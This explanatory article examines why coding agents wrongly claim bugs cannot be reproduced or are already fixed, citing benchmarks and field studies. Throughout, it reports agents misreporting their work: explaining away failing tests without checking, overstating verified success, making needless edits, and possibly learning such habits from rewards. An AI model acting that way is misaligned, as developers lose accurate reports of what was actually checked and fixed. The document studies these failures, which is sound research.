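# Why coding agents wrongly say a bug cannot be reproduced: imitated human text or training rewards

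## What a cannot-reproduce claim is, and the two explanations for it

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a software project, running commands in it and editing its files. Developers now give these agents bug reports and expect them to fix the bugs. Sometimes the agent fixes nothing and replies that it cannot reproduce the bug, or that somebody has already fixed it, when the bug is still there. Such a reply is a false dismissal. One explanation is that the model learned the habit from human bug discussions in its training text. Another is that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, rewarded such replies. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other on false dismissals, so most of the evidence comes from related behaviours.

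Suppose a user of a small spreadsheet library files this bug report: "CSV export loses the last row when the table has exactly 1,000 rows. Version 4.2. I expected 1,000 rows in the file and got 999." A coding agent works on it for four minutes and answers: "I could not reproduce this on the current version. A recent change seems to have fixed it." Whether the user should believe this depends on what the agent did in those four minutes.

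### What reproducing a bug takes

Reproducing a bug means making the failure happen again, on demand, in a copy of the software that one can inspect. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) cites earlier work on what developers need for this: a description of what the software did and what it should have done, and the steps that trigger the fault. Reports often lack some of this information, and in one count the paper cites, 49% give no steps. When developers fail to reproduce a bug, they may close its report in the issue tracker (the system a project uses to manage bug reports) under a label such as "Works For Me" or "Cannot Reproduce". About 17% of reports are non-reproducible, according to an earlier estimate.

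Rahman and colleagues read 576 reports with such a label, from the Firefox browser and the Eclipse programming environment, and identified 11 factors behind the failures to reproduce. In some cases there is nothing left to fix, because a recent release already contains the fix or the user mistook a missing feature for a defect. In others the bug still exists, but it appears only intermittently, the report omits something essential, or the developer lacks the access needed to trigger it. A developer's label therefore records a failed attempt to reproduce the bug and gives little information about the bug itself.

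A careful attempt to reproduce a bug usually yields a reproduction test, a small program that fails while the bug exists and passes after a fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) instructs agents to explore the project, write a script that triggers the error, run it to confirm, build it into the project's own tests, and submit it only if it fails. The agent in *Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also drafts a possible fix and checks that the test passes with the fix in place.

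A test that fails in just the way the report describes is good evidence that the bug exists, but a passing test is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the test itself may be wrong. *DPIAgent* (2026) accordingly prompts the agent to revisit its understanding of the bug and revise the test if it passes. But that prompt assumes the bug is real. An agent that handles live reports can't be sure of that, and at some point it has to stop revising the test and report what it found.

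### How a coding agent gets from report to reply

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex works. A program sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a request to use a tool ("run this command") or a final message. If the model returns a tool request, the program runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, until the model returns a message instead of a tool request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides that agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

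The model chooses how much of this to do. Its final message is also generated text, and nothing in the loop, as Bolin describes it, compares that message with the earlier command outputs. An agent can write "I could not reproduce this" after forty attempts or after none, and the loop ends the same way.

### True, mistaken, or without grounds

In the missing-row example, a developer may have repaired the export code last week, making the report stale and the reply true and useful. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this situation in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They put the correct fix into a project, then give the agent the old report. The right response is to abstain, which means finishing without changing the program's code. In a second version, the earlier fix is wrong or incomplete, so "already fixed" is false even though the code contains a patch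 aimed at the problem. The agent can tell the two situations apart only by checking how the program behaves.

Or perhaps the agent did check, but made an honest error because the check misled it. Its script may have exported 1,000 rows and found 1,000 lines in the file, but one of those lines was the header, so a row was missing. Or the script may have loaded a newer copy of the library from elsewhere on the machine instead of the project's own version. Agents make similar mistakes when they declare a repair successful. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations between developers and agents. One agent announced that a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that belonged to an older version. Another tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real application, got a pass in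 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that startup should now work, but the program still hung when the user tried it.

The remaining possibility is that the agent skimmed the export code, ran nothing, and reported that the bug could not be reproduced. It then had no adequate grounds for the claim, though the claim might still be true by luck. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish claims that the agent's records contradict from claims that go beyond those records, and they note that lack of support does not make a claim false.

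Researchers differ on where honest error ends. Yang and colleagues count both the health check and the plugin test as unfaithful reporting, because the agents claimed more than their checks had established. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, is more lenient. It counts a final report as unsupported only when the agent's own records contradict it, and a later failure on unseen cases does not count against the report. Suppose the agent exported ten rows, saw ten rows, and declared the 1,000-row bug gone. Its records would not contradict its report, even though its script ignored the exact condition the user had named. The stricter standard seems better for bug reports, because they usually state what a check would have to cover. Under that standard, an honest error is a check that addressed the reported condition but had a flaw the agent had no evident reason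 to notice.

### What each stage of training can teach

Training begins with text prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) says that a base model is made by training a model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum discussions, and that to predict a forum discussion well, the model must simulate the people in it, with their goals and ways of writing. Issue-tracker threads are forum discussions, so this stage can teach the model what maintainers write when they close a report, and what sort of report tends to get that answer. It is less suited to teaching the model how to try to reproduce a bug, because a closing comment may give the verdict without describing the attempt. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that base models treat an instruction as text to continue, and reproduce the patterns of their training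 data indiscriminately.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on example conversations and tasks with good answers. These examples can teach the model to answer requests, call tools, and write a final report in the expected tone. Whether it also learns to test before dismissing a bug presumably depends on whether the examples show that.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes complete attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a set of tests, another model or a person. Training then makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, producing an RL-trained model. Coding tasks commonly use an outcome reward, which scores only the end result. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's account of one of its models, each rollout starts with a fresh copy of a project, the agent writes a patch, and tests return pass or fail.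 The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also describes a reward for the whole attempt, based on whether the agent completed the task, with separate penalties for malformed tool requests.

In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) describe training runs in which the model attempts each task several times. Each attempt, or rollout, gets an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the average reward of its group. If two of eight rollouts pass every hidden test (a test the agent cannot see), the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful rollouts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others, including the closing messages. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero, and Mehta and Chen drop the group.

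Training with a reward this crude can still produce habits that nobody demonstrated. Mehta and Chen did not directly reward the model for writing its own tests, yet the share of attempts in which it created its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. It is hard, though, to use such a reward to teach a behaviour that the model never tries. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after a long plateau. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. With partial credit for near misses, training could instil behaviours that were almost absent at the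 start.

Real training sequences vary. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, places preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers of some open models have published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several of these models, including a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. Outsiders can use these checkpoints to look for the stage at which a behaviour first appears.

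### Two causal claims and a rival

According to the imitation explanation, an agent falsely dismisses bugs because its training text contains many human dismissals in similar situations, and its reply continues that pattern. If so, a model trained the same way but without the discussions containing those dismissals should falsely dismiss bugs less often.

According to the reward explanation, false dismissals became more common during reinforcement learning because rollouts that ended in one scored better than the other things the model tried on the same tasks. If so, changing the part of the reward that favoured them should make them less common, even if the training text stays the same. Both explanations can be true, since a reward can amplify a phrase that the model learned from the text.

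To test whether the reward caused false dismissals, a developer would remove the feature that supposedly favoured them without adding new pressure against them. A heavy penalty could make false dismissals disappear whatever had caused them, so its success would provide very little evidence about their origin. Similarly, deleting human dismissals from the training text would test whether they caused the behaviour, whereas adding thousands of counterexamples could suppress it whatever the cause.

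The reward explanation also has a problem, because an agent that changes nothing when the bug is real should fail the hidden tests and receive no reward. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning distorts agents' judgement in the opposite direction. They think training on tasks that nearly always require a change makes agents edit code that is already correct. Anyone who blames the reward for false dismissals therefore has to identify a grader that could score a dismissal higher than an attempted fix.

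Imitation and training rewards each have to explain false cannot-reproduce claims better than honest error does. In an honest error, the agent tries to reproduce the bug, its check is flawed, and it reports what it saw. This requires no learned habit of dismissing bugs. If honest error is the cause, false claims should become less common when the agent has the right software version, complete steps and a working environment, even with no change to its training. Support for imitation or rewards has to come from cases in which the agent dismissed a bug without adequate grounds.

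Even those cases need careful interpretation. A report without steps makes an honest failure more likely, but human maintainers also tend to close such reports as non-reproducible, so a rise in dismissals on vague reports fits honest error and imitation equally well. Honest error is also not entirely separate from training, because an agent partly learns how carefully to check. Mehta and Chen found that before reinforcement learning, their model often ran checks that missed its own mistake. In one task it ran the existing tests and reported a change as verified, though none of those tests covered the new behaviour. After training, it wrote a test for that behaviour, and when the test failed, it found the fault.

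### What depends on the answer

If imitation is the main cause, developers could filter the tracker discussions in the training data, or add examples in which an agent runs a proper test before it closes a report. If the reward is the main cause, cleaner text will probably help only for a while, because each further round of reinforcement learning would favour the dismissals again, so developers would have to change the grading. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits claimed success without looking at the records rewards agents for what they report rather than what they did, and that training on its scores may reinforce the behaviour. The ETH SRI Lab, which created the benchmark of already-fixed bugs, also points to reward design as the underlying problem with needless edits, and regards better prompts as a stopgap.

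Acting on the wrong explanation can waste effort or make agents worse. Changing the pre-training text means repeating the longest stage of training, possibly for no benefit. Penalizing every "cannot reproduce" is easier, but it would also penalize the correct ones and push agents towards the needless patches that Gloaguen and colleagues documented. If most false dismissals turn out to be honest errors, the first step is to give agents the right version of the software, an environment in which it runs, and bug reports with steps to trigger the fault.

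## How often agents leave a real bug unfixed or misreport their work

Nobody seems to have published a count of false dismissals. No system card (a developer's report on how it tested a new model) or 2026 study appears to treat them as a separate category. But researchers have counted related behaviours, such as leaving broken code untouched or explaining away a failing test. Those counts give some idea of where false dismissals are likely and where they must be rare.

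### Agents usually change something

Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench, a benchmark of already-fixed bugs, from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports about open-source Python projects, from which human engineers had already removed vague reports and unfair tests. The researchers picked 200 tasks at random, applied the correct fix to each, and tested five models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B), each in its developer's own agent program. An agent succeeded if it left the code unchanged. It could still add tests, comments or documentation, which the researchers removed from the patch before checking whether it was empty.

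The agents edited correct code in 35 to 65% of cases when given only the bug report, even though the software ran and the most recent entry in the project's history was the fix. When the researchers removed the history and left the agent to install the software, the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged fell from 65.0% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's share fell from 60.5% to 52.5%. Adding a correct test for the fixed bug, which an agent could run, raised the shares only to 72.7% and 70.0%.

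A smaller experiment had similar results. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) applied the correct fix in 10 tasks before running four models 50 times each. Each model edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of its runs, and only GPT-5 often returned an empty patch (40%).

These agents err by doing too much rather than by dismissing a bug. In Mehta's main experiment, on 50 tasks where nobody had touched the bug, most agents also submitted a patch in nearly every run. GPT-5 submitted one in all 250 of its runs, although it fixed the bug in only 44% of them. Llama 4 Maverick submitted a patch in 99% of runs and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 70%, but on the tasks where it never submitted a patch, it was stuck repeating the same commands and had not decided that there was no bug.

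So when a report is clear, nobody has yet tried to fix the bug, and the agent's task is to fix it, false dismissals without a patch can account for only a few cases. Bug reports outside benchmarks are often less clear, and some concern code that somebody has already tried to repair.

### A wrong fix changes the picture

Gloaguen and colleagues made the version with a wrong fix by asking a weak model, GPT-5 nano, to fix the bugs. They kept 150 tasks in which its patch failed the tests and left that patch in the project, so an agent that abstained on these tasks was making a mistake.

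Sonnet 4.6 left the broken code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. They fixed the bug in 8.7% and 5.3%.

How often agents abstained depended heavily on their instructions. On the correctly fixed tasks, the researchers compared four prompts: the bug report alone; instructions to edit the code to address the report; instructions to reproduce the issue and then fix it; and instructions to reproduce the issue but, if it was gone, to report that and change nothing. They repeated the first and fourth prompts on the tasks with a wrong fix. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent abstained.

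| Instruction | Correct fix, Sonnet 4.6 | Correct fix, GPT-5.4 mini | Wrong fix, Sonnet 4.6 | Wrong fix, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Reproduce, then fix | 65.5% | 47.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Reproduce, then fix or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

An agent that could tell whether the bug was still there would score near 100% in the two "correct fix" columns and near zero in the two "wrong fix" columns. But neither model abstained more often when the bug was gone than when it was still present, under either of the prompts the researchers tried on both models.

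Explicit permission to abstain raised correct abstentions by 15.5 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for GPT-5.4 mini, but it also raised incorrect ones by about 11 and 16 points. It seems to have made the agents more reluctant to edit in general and only slightly better at judging when they should. The permission did measurable harm only on code that already contained an attempted fix. On untouched bugs, Sonnet 4.6 fixed 72.5% with the permission and 72.0% without it.

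The comparison between correct and wrong fixes is rough because the tasks differ. Keeping only tasks that GPT-5 nano had failed left a hard set. Sonnet 4.6 solved 27.3% of them and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%, even when starting from untouched code. Subtle bugs are harder to notice and to fix, which could explain some of the abstentions.

When the code already contained a wrong fix, Sonnet 4.6 edited it in 29.3% of cases and succeeded in 8.7%, so about 30% of its edits worked. About 23% of GPT-5.4 mini's edits worked. Both rates are close to what the models managed on untouched code. The wrong fix apparently did little to make the repair harder and mostly stopped the agents from attempting one, unless they happened to attempt the easier cases. Each model made about 19 fewer successful repairs per 100 tasks than it did starting from untouched code. This loss is smaller than the abstention rates suggest,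 because in most of the other cases where an agent made no edit, an attempt would probably have failed.

Many of these abstentions could be honest errors. An incomplete fix may handle the exact example in the bug report but fail the hidden tests on a related case, so an agent could run the reported steps, see the right output and stop. Distinguishing these agents from ones that never checked requires looking at what they did before stopping.

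### What the agents did before deciding

Gloaguen and colleagues looked at this for Sonnet 4.6 on the correctly fixed tasks. They defined ten behaviours, such as "checks the project's history" or "reproduces the issue before editing", and had GPT-5.4 label each run from its commands and their outputs. On 50 runs that humans also labelled, 80.5% of GPT-5.4's labels matched the human labels, and it found 75.0% of the behaviours the humans had marked.

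When the prompt contained only the bug report, agents were more careful in runs where they correctly abstained than in runs where they made a needless edit. They checked the project's history in 63.8% of the correct abstentions, against 31.4% of the other runs, and tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49.2%, against 30.0%.

Sonnet 4.6 made roughly half of its correct abstentions without trying to trigger the reported failure. The labelling model missed some attempts, so the true share of abstentions with an attempt is probably higher than 49.2%, but many of these agents must have relied on reading the code or the history. That shortcut works when the latest change is a good fix, but leads to a false "already fixed" when it is a bad one. This would explain the high abstention rates on the wrongly fixed tasks, but it is a guess, because the researchers published no comparable breakdown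 for those tasks.

The traces also show that an agent may edit code even after recognizing that the bug is already fixed. Told to reproduce and then fix the bug, Sonnet 4.6 recognized that it was already fixed in 79.5% of runs but abstained in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it edited code it had found to be correct. When the prompt also allowed it to abstain, it recognized the fix about equally often (81.0%) and abstained in 80.5% of runs. When it was given only the bug report, its needless edits often had little to do with that report. In 87.1% of those runs it repaired a similar problem instead, and in 47.1% it made a change that had no effect on the program's behavior.

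Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agent's idea of what counts as success matters more than its ability to notice the fix. The wording of the "reproduce, then fix" prompt supports this conclusion, because it included instructions to fix the issue and confirm that the bug could no longer be reproduced, but none for cases where there was nothing to reproduce.

More reasoning effort didn't help GPT-5.4 mini much. Across four increasing effort levels, its correct abstention rate was 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8%, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. The researchers take this null result as a sign that needless editing does not come from too little reasoning. But they reported it only for correctly fixed code. We still don't know whether more effort would help an agent notice that an existing fix is wrong, which is what matters for false dismissals.

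Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning causes the needless edits, but their experiments can't test this because they neither trained a model nor compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Even if they are right, this explains only one of the two errors, because a model that had simply learned to edit at every opportunity would not leave 70% or more of the broken fixes in place. That second error must have another cause, which could be honest mistakes, a habit learned from text, or a reward that sometimes favours stopping.

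### An empty patch is not a false claim

FixedBench scores only the agent's patch, not its final message, so the 93.6% in the table is not a rate of false dismissals.

Suppose somebody has patched the spreadsheet library from the earlier example, but the export still loses a row in some tables. An agent that leaves the code alone might write that the bug is already fixed, which would be a false dismissal, or it might write that the patch is incomplete and that it could not find a better one. The second message is honest and useful, but both get the same score. An agent that only writes a new test to expose the remaining fault also gets that score, because the researchers ignored changes to tests.

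An agent can also declare a bug already fixed and then tidy some nearby code, as Sonnet 4.6 did on correctly fixed tasks. If the bug were still there, this would be a false dismissal, but FixedBench would record an edit. The abstention rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of false dismissals.

The prompt that allowed abstention told the agent either to report that the issue was gone and change nothing, or to fix it. An agent that followed this instruction and changed nothing was in effect claiming that the bug no longer existed. The 81.3% and 93.6% figures are therefore the closest published numbers to a false-dismissal rate, though they cover only two models on a hard set of tasks with a misleading patch in place. Some of those agents may have given up without claiming the bug was gone. Reading their final messages would show whether they had, and would take much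 less work than running the benchmark.

### Failing tests that agents explain away

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of what agents say, although the benchmark is about a different problem. Ten agents built software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. Some ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results are much more recent than FixedBench's. The agents didn't learn whether they had passed the hidden tests and had to rely on tests they ran themselves.

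Across all ten agents, 367 stages ended with the agent's last test still failing. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before it started. An agent can check this simply by running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage. The agents did this in 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%). Tencent's own model, Hunyuan 4 Preview, did it in 5 of its 44 cases.

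Three language models labelled these runs by majority vote. One of the researchers then labelled a sample without seeing their answers, and agreed with them in 41 of 44 cases about whether the agent had evidence for its explanation, so the lack of checking looks real. The number of false explanations is much less clear. In 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing test, the code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, so some of those failures may well have been unrelated, as the agent said.

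An agent can also dismiss a real bug with a true explanation. When each stage of a task builds on the last, a mistake the agent makes in the first stage is "pre-existing" by the second. Wang and colleagues found that after a failed stage, the agents overlooked their own earlier error 94.9% of the time. An agent could run the test on the code it started the second stage with, see it fail there too, and correctly report that the failure is old, even though the agent caused it.

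This resembles a false dismissal because the agent gives a reassuring explanation for a failure without running the quick test that would support it. But no user had reported a bug or was waiting for a reply about the failing tests, which the agent had chosen to run. That may make the failures easier to dismiss. Gloaguen and colleagues compare needless edits to sycophancy, because the agent accepts the user's premise that there is a bug. If they are right, agents may trust a user's complaint more than a failing test that only the agent has seen, and the 87.5% figure would overstate how readily agents dismiss bug reports.

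### What turns up in real work

Benchmarks don't include a developer who might object to the agent's work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed doubtful cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

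Agents gave a wrong account of their own work (inaccurate self-reporting) in 22.58% of the episodes. The episodes include only occasions when something had already gone wrong, so this figure is not the rate of misreporting across all sessions.

Tang and colleagues have no category for false dismissals, and their definitions would divide them between two categories. "I could not reproduce this" would count as self-reporting if the agent had made no real attempt, because it is a statement about the agent's own work. "This is already fixed" is about the code and belongs under what they call wrong project diagnosis (11.56% of episodes). One of their examples of a wrong diagnosis is effectively a false dismissal. A developer pasted in build errors that named particular source files. The agent replied that those old files didn't exist in the current project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting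 service. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files.

That developer noticed, but Tang and colleagues could count only problems that somebody objected to in the conversation, and false dismissals are unusually likely to go unchallenged. Developers tend to notice a wrong patch when the program still fails, whereas a developer who believes that a bug is already fixed may close the report and move on, leaving no objection in the log to count.

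Inaccurate self-reporting rose as a share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems per user message became less common overall. The rise may partly reflect a change in the mix of agents. Self-reporting problems make up a larger share in command-line agents (26.66%) than in agents built into a code editor (20.36%), and the command-line sessions come mostly from the later months. Within each group, the rise was not statistically significant.

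Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and compared the claims in each with the agent's records, whether or not the user had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They present these figures as a description of their sample, which comes from developers who chose to publish their logs, not as an estimate for coding agents in general.

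To classify unfaithful claims, they used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. These cases came from Tang and colleagues' self-reporting category, so the two studies are not independent evidence. By far the largest group, at 69.3%, overstated what the agent had achieved. False dismissals again have no category of their own and could fall under several. An agent that invents a clean result for its reproduction attempt would be misreporting the outcome of a check (6.2% of claims). A claim that a problem is completely gone would count as overstated completeness (32.4%), and a confident but unproven account of the failure's cause would count as an unsupported causal explanation (7.4%).

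A smaller category, crediting work to the wrong version of the software, includes a claim much like "already fixed". An agent wrote a repair for a project's release process and told the user it was "already on that PR", meaning the set of changes the user was asking about. The project had merged those changes more than an hour before the agent wrote the repair, so the merged version didn't contain it.

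Other counts of misreporting are far lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 sessions, found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of its sessions from SWE-chat, the same public collection that Yang and colleagues used. The rates differ mostly because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim in a report, whereas this paper counted an overstatement as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. Its scoring guide defines overselling as leaving the user with a picture that is better or more verified than the evidence supports. That would cover a baseless "could not reproduce", but the guide doesn't list such claims separately, and the published rate doesn't separate them from other overselling.

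Rates may be changing quickly from one model to the next. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Much of the FixedBench analysis is based on Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model might do much better on the wrongly fixed tasks, but nobody appears to have published a rerun. The FeatureArc results are a reason not to assume it would, since they come from current agents, which still usually gave unchecked explanations.

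### How often agents simply misread the code

None of these rates shows how many wrong statements were honest errors. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common honest misreading is. The researchers took 400 attempts by four open-weight models at SWE-bench Pro tasks and extracted every checkable claim from the models' written reasoning, an average of 191 per attempt. They then had another agent compare each claim with the code and the task description. At least 9.6% of all claims were wrong, and 13.5% of claims about how the existing code behaved.

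Most of these errors did no harm, and 96.7% of the successful attempts contained at least one, but some did matter. In one case, the model stated in its reasoning that the code already handled all of a series of numbered email fields, when it handled only the first two, and then submitted an incorrect patch. On a slightly different task, the same misreading could have led it to report that there was nothing to fix.

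The researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches back to a wrong claim of this sort. They then replayed the attempts, correcting the claim just before the model submitted its work. In 89.0% of cases, the model then repaired the fault linked to the claim, which is what we would expect if the claims were honest mistakes. Nobody has yet tried the same correction on agents that abstained from fixing a real bug. If those agents then fixed the bug as readily, there would be much less reason to blame a learned habit of dismissing bugs.

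## How human bug discussions could teach the habit

Imitation is the simplest explanation for false dismissals that are not honest errors. People regularly dismiss bug reports, often in stock phrases, and some language models were trained on millions of these discussions. It is less certain that an agent's working session looks enough like a bug discussion to bring out the habit.

### How often people dismiss reports, and how often they are wrong

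The estimate that 17% of bug reports are non-reproducible comes from *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014). The study covered the issue trackers of five open-source projects and one company, excluding duplicates, invalid reports and feature requests. Developers had closed 32,124 of the remaining 188,319 reports as non-reproducible at least once. The rate ranged from 4% at the company to 28% for Firefox. Rahman (2022) later counted 1,274 non-reproducible reports and 8,909 reproducible ones for the core of Firefox over two years, a rate of about 13%.

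In newer data, people reject even more reports, but seldom on these grounds. *ISSUELIGHTER* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 520 recent reports to three Python projects, pandas, scikit-learn and mypy. The maintainers rejected 257 of them. In 26 cases nobody could reproduce the problem, and in 13 a later version had already fixed it. Together, these are 7.5% of all reports. More often, in 97 cases, the user had misunderstood how the software was supposed to behave.

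Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues also read 1,643 non-reproducible reports to find out why developers could not reproduce the bugs. In 45% of them, another change had already fixed the bug. Differences between the user's and the developer's machines accounted for 24%, missing information for 14%, and disagreement about what the software should do for 12%. Rahman and colleagues found that the most common cause (about 29%) was that the report duplicated another bug, which developers may already have fixed. The other causes varied a lot by project. Intermittent bugs made up 26% of the Firefox reports and 3% of the Eclipse ones, while missing information accounted for under 2% in Firefox and 14% in Eclipse.

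Many of these closures were right. Developers later marked only 3% of the non-reproducible reports as fixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues checked 120 of those and found that about two-thirds had received a code patch, so roughly 2% of all non-reproducible reports were real bugs that somebody later fixed. That is a minimum, because a wrongly closed report is counted only if somebody later shows that the bug is real. At the company, where more was presumably at stake, developers later marked 17% of non-reproducible reports as fixed, compared with 1% at Firefox. Ran and colleagues found four wrong rejections when their agent disagreed with the maintainers. They refiled the reports with the agent's evidence, and the maintainers accepted all four.

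This is a problem for the imitation explanation. If people are mostly right when they write "works for me", a model that had learned both their words and their judgement would mostly be right too. Imitation can explain false dismissals only if the model learned the words without the judgement.

### Bug discussions in the training data

At least some models have been trained on a lot of text from issue trackers. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on an open code model, lists about 30.9 million GitHub conversations, which total 54.4 gigabytes, or 7.1% of the training mix. The developers turned each conversation into one document with a start marker, the title, the comments in order under anonymous speaker names, and another marker if someone had closed the issue. Training on this format teaches a model to predict the next comment and whether the issue is about to be closed.

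The successor model's report, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), gives the amounts in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Issues supply 11.06 billion tokens, and pull requests (proposed code changes, with the discussion around them) supply 19.54 billion. These are 1.2% and 2.1% of the 913 billion tokens in the largest model's training data. Training went through that data about four and a half times, so that model processed roughly 50 billion tokens of issue discussions.

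In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text, including GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, Stack Exchange questions, and two decades of Ubuntu chat logs. They say that discussions like these can help a model learn to follow a conversation. They also trained two models on the collection and released the training data and checkpoints, so anyone can search the data for replies that dismiss a bug as not reproducible.

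None of these papers seems to report how many dismissals this text contains. StarCoder's marker records that somebody closed an issue but not why, so a researcher would have to find the dismissals by reading or classifying the comments. The 17% figure cannot simply be applied here, because it comes from Bugzilla and Jira trackers, which have their own labels and customs.

Much less is known about closed models, which power most of the agents in the FixedBench experiments. *StarCoder* said in 2023 that companies selling access to their models had not published comprehensive information on how they made them, and no later disclosure seems to give the share of training text that came from issue trackers. Since GitHub discussions are public and plentiful, these models were presumably trained on them. But outsiders don't know how many were used, or whether the developers filtered out curt replies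 or added their own triage examples.

### From a report to a likely reply

A base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text in front of it. Suppose that text is the report about the missing spreadsheet row, laid out as a tracker thread. The training data contains many threads that open in a similar way. In some, the next person asks for a sample file, confirms the bug or links to a patch. In others, the next person writes that it works on the current version and closes the report. If training has gone well, the model gives that last reply about the probability with which people wrote it after similar reports:

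P(dismissal | context)

The context is everything the model has been given so far, including the bug report, the instructions and any command output. The model samples its reply from a probability distribution over possible replies given that context, and sometimes the sampled reply dismisses the bug report.

The 17%, however, is the share of reports that are closed as non-reproducible at some point. In the data of Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues, non-reproducible reports average 5.1 comments and other reports 5.9. If each non-reproducible report contains one dismissing comment, only about 3% of all comments are dismissals. A model that predicted the next comment at a random point in a random thread should therefore produce a dismissal about 3% of the time.

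An agent doesn't work at a random point in a random thread, though. The share of dismissals in the training text is an average over all the contexts c in that text:

share in the training text = sum over c of P(c) × P(dismissal | c)

To get the agent's rate, we have to replace P(c) with how often the agent encounters each context. Its contexts contain tool descriptions, file listings and an instruction to fix something, which are rare in bug threads. The agent's rate could be far above 17% or close to zero, depending on what those contexts resemble.

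Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let w be the probability, judging from the context, that the text is a tracker discussion and not some other kind of text, such as a record of a coding session. Suppose that in tracker discussions people dismiss 10% of clear reports and 40% of vague ones, and that in other text the rate is 2% for both. Then:

P(dismissal | context) = w × (tracker rate) + (1 − w) × 2%

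If w is 0.1, the model dismisses 2.8% of clear reports and 5.8% of vague ones. If w is 0.5, it dismisses 6% and 21%. The two cases have the same bugs and training text and differ only in framing. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning then change these rates again, so even a perfect count of dismissals in the training text would not give us the rate for a finished agent.

### Verdicts without the work

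A developer may spend an afternoon trying to trigger a bug but write only one line about it in the tracker, so most of that work goes unrecorded.

Saha and Chaparro (2025), in *Decoding the Issue Resolution Process in Practice via Issue Report Analysis*, looked for traces of each stage of work in 356 Firefox issue reports. They found code changes in 92.1% of the reports but attempts to reproduce the problem in only 13.2%, or 17% of defect reports alone. They sampled only issues that developers had resolved as fixed. The figure could well be higher for reports closed as non-reproducible, because Saha and Chaparro found that people tend to mention reproduction when it is difficult.

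Some developers who dismiss a bug describe what they tried. One developer of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, listed four combinations of browser and Windows version before giving up on a bug. A Firefox developer measured memory use on two laptops, changed a setting, restarted and measured again. But Rahman and colleagues also quote "No further feedback, closing", which describes no attempt to reproduce the bug. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues add that many developers label a bug non-reproducible when they mean that it is unimportant, irrelevant or already fixed. Even the careful comments only summarize the work and omit the commands and output.

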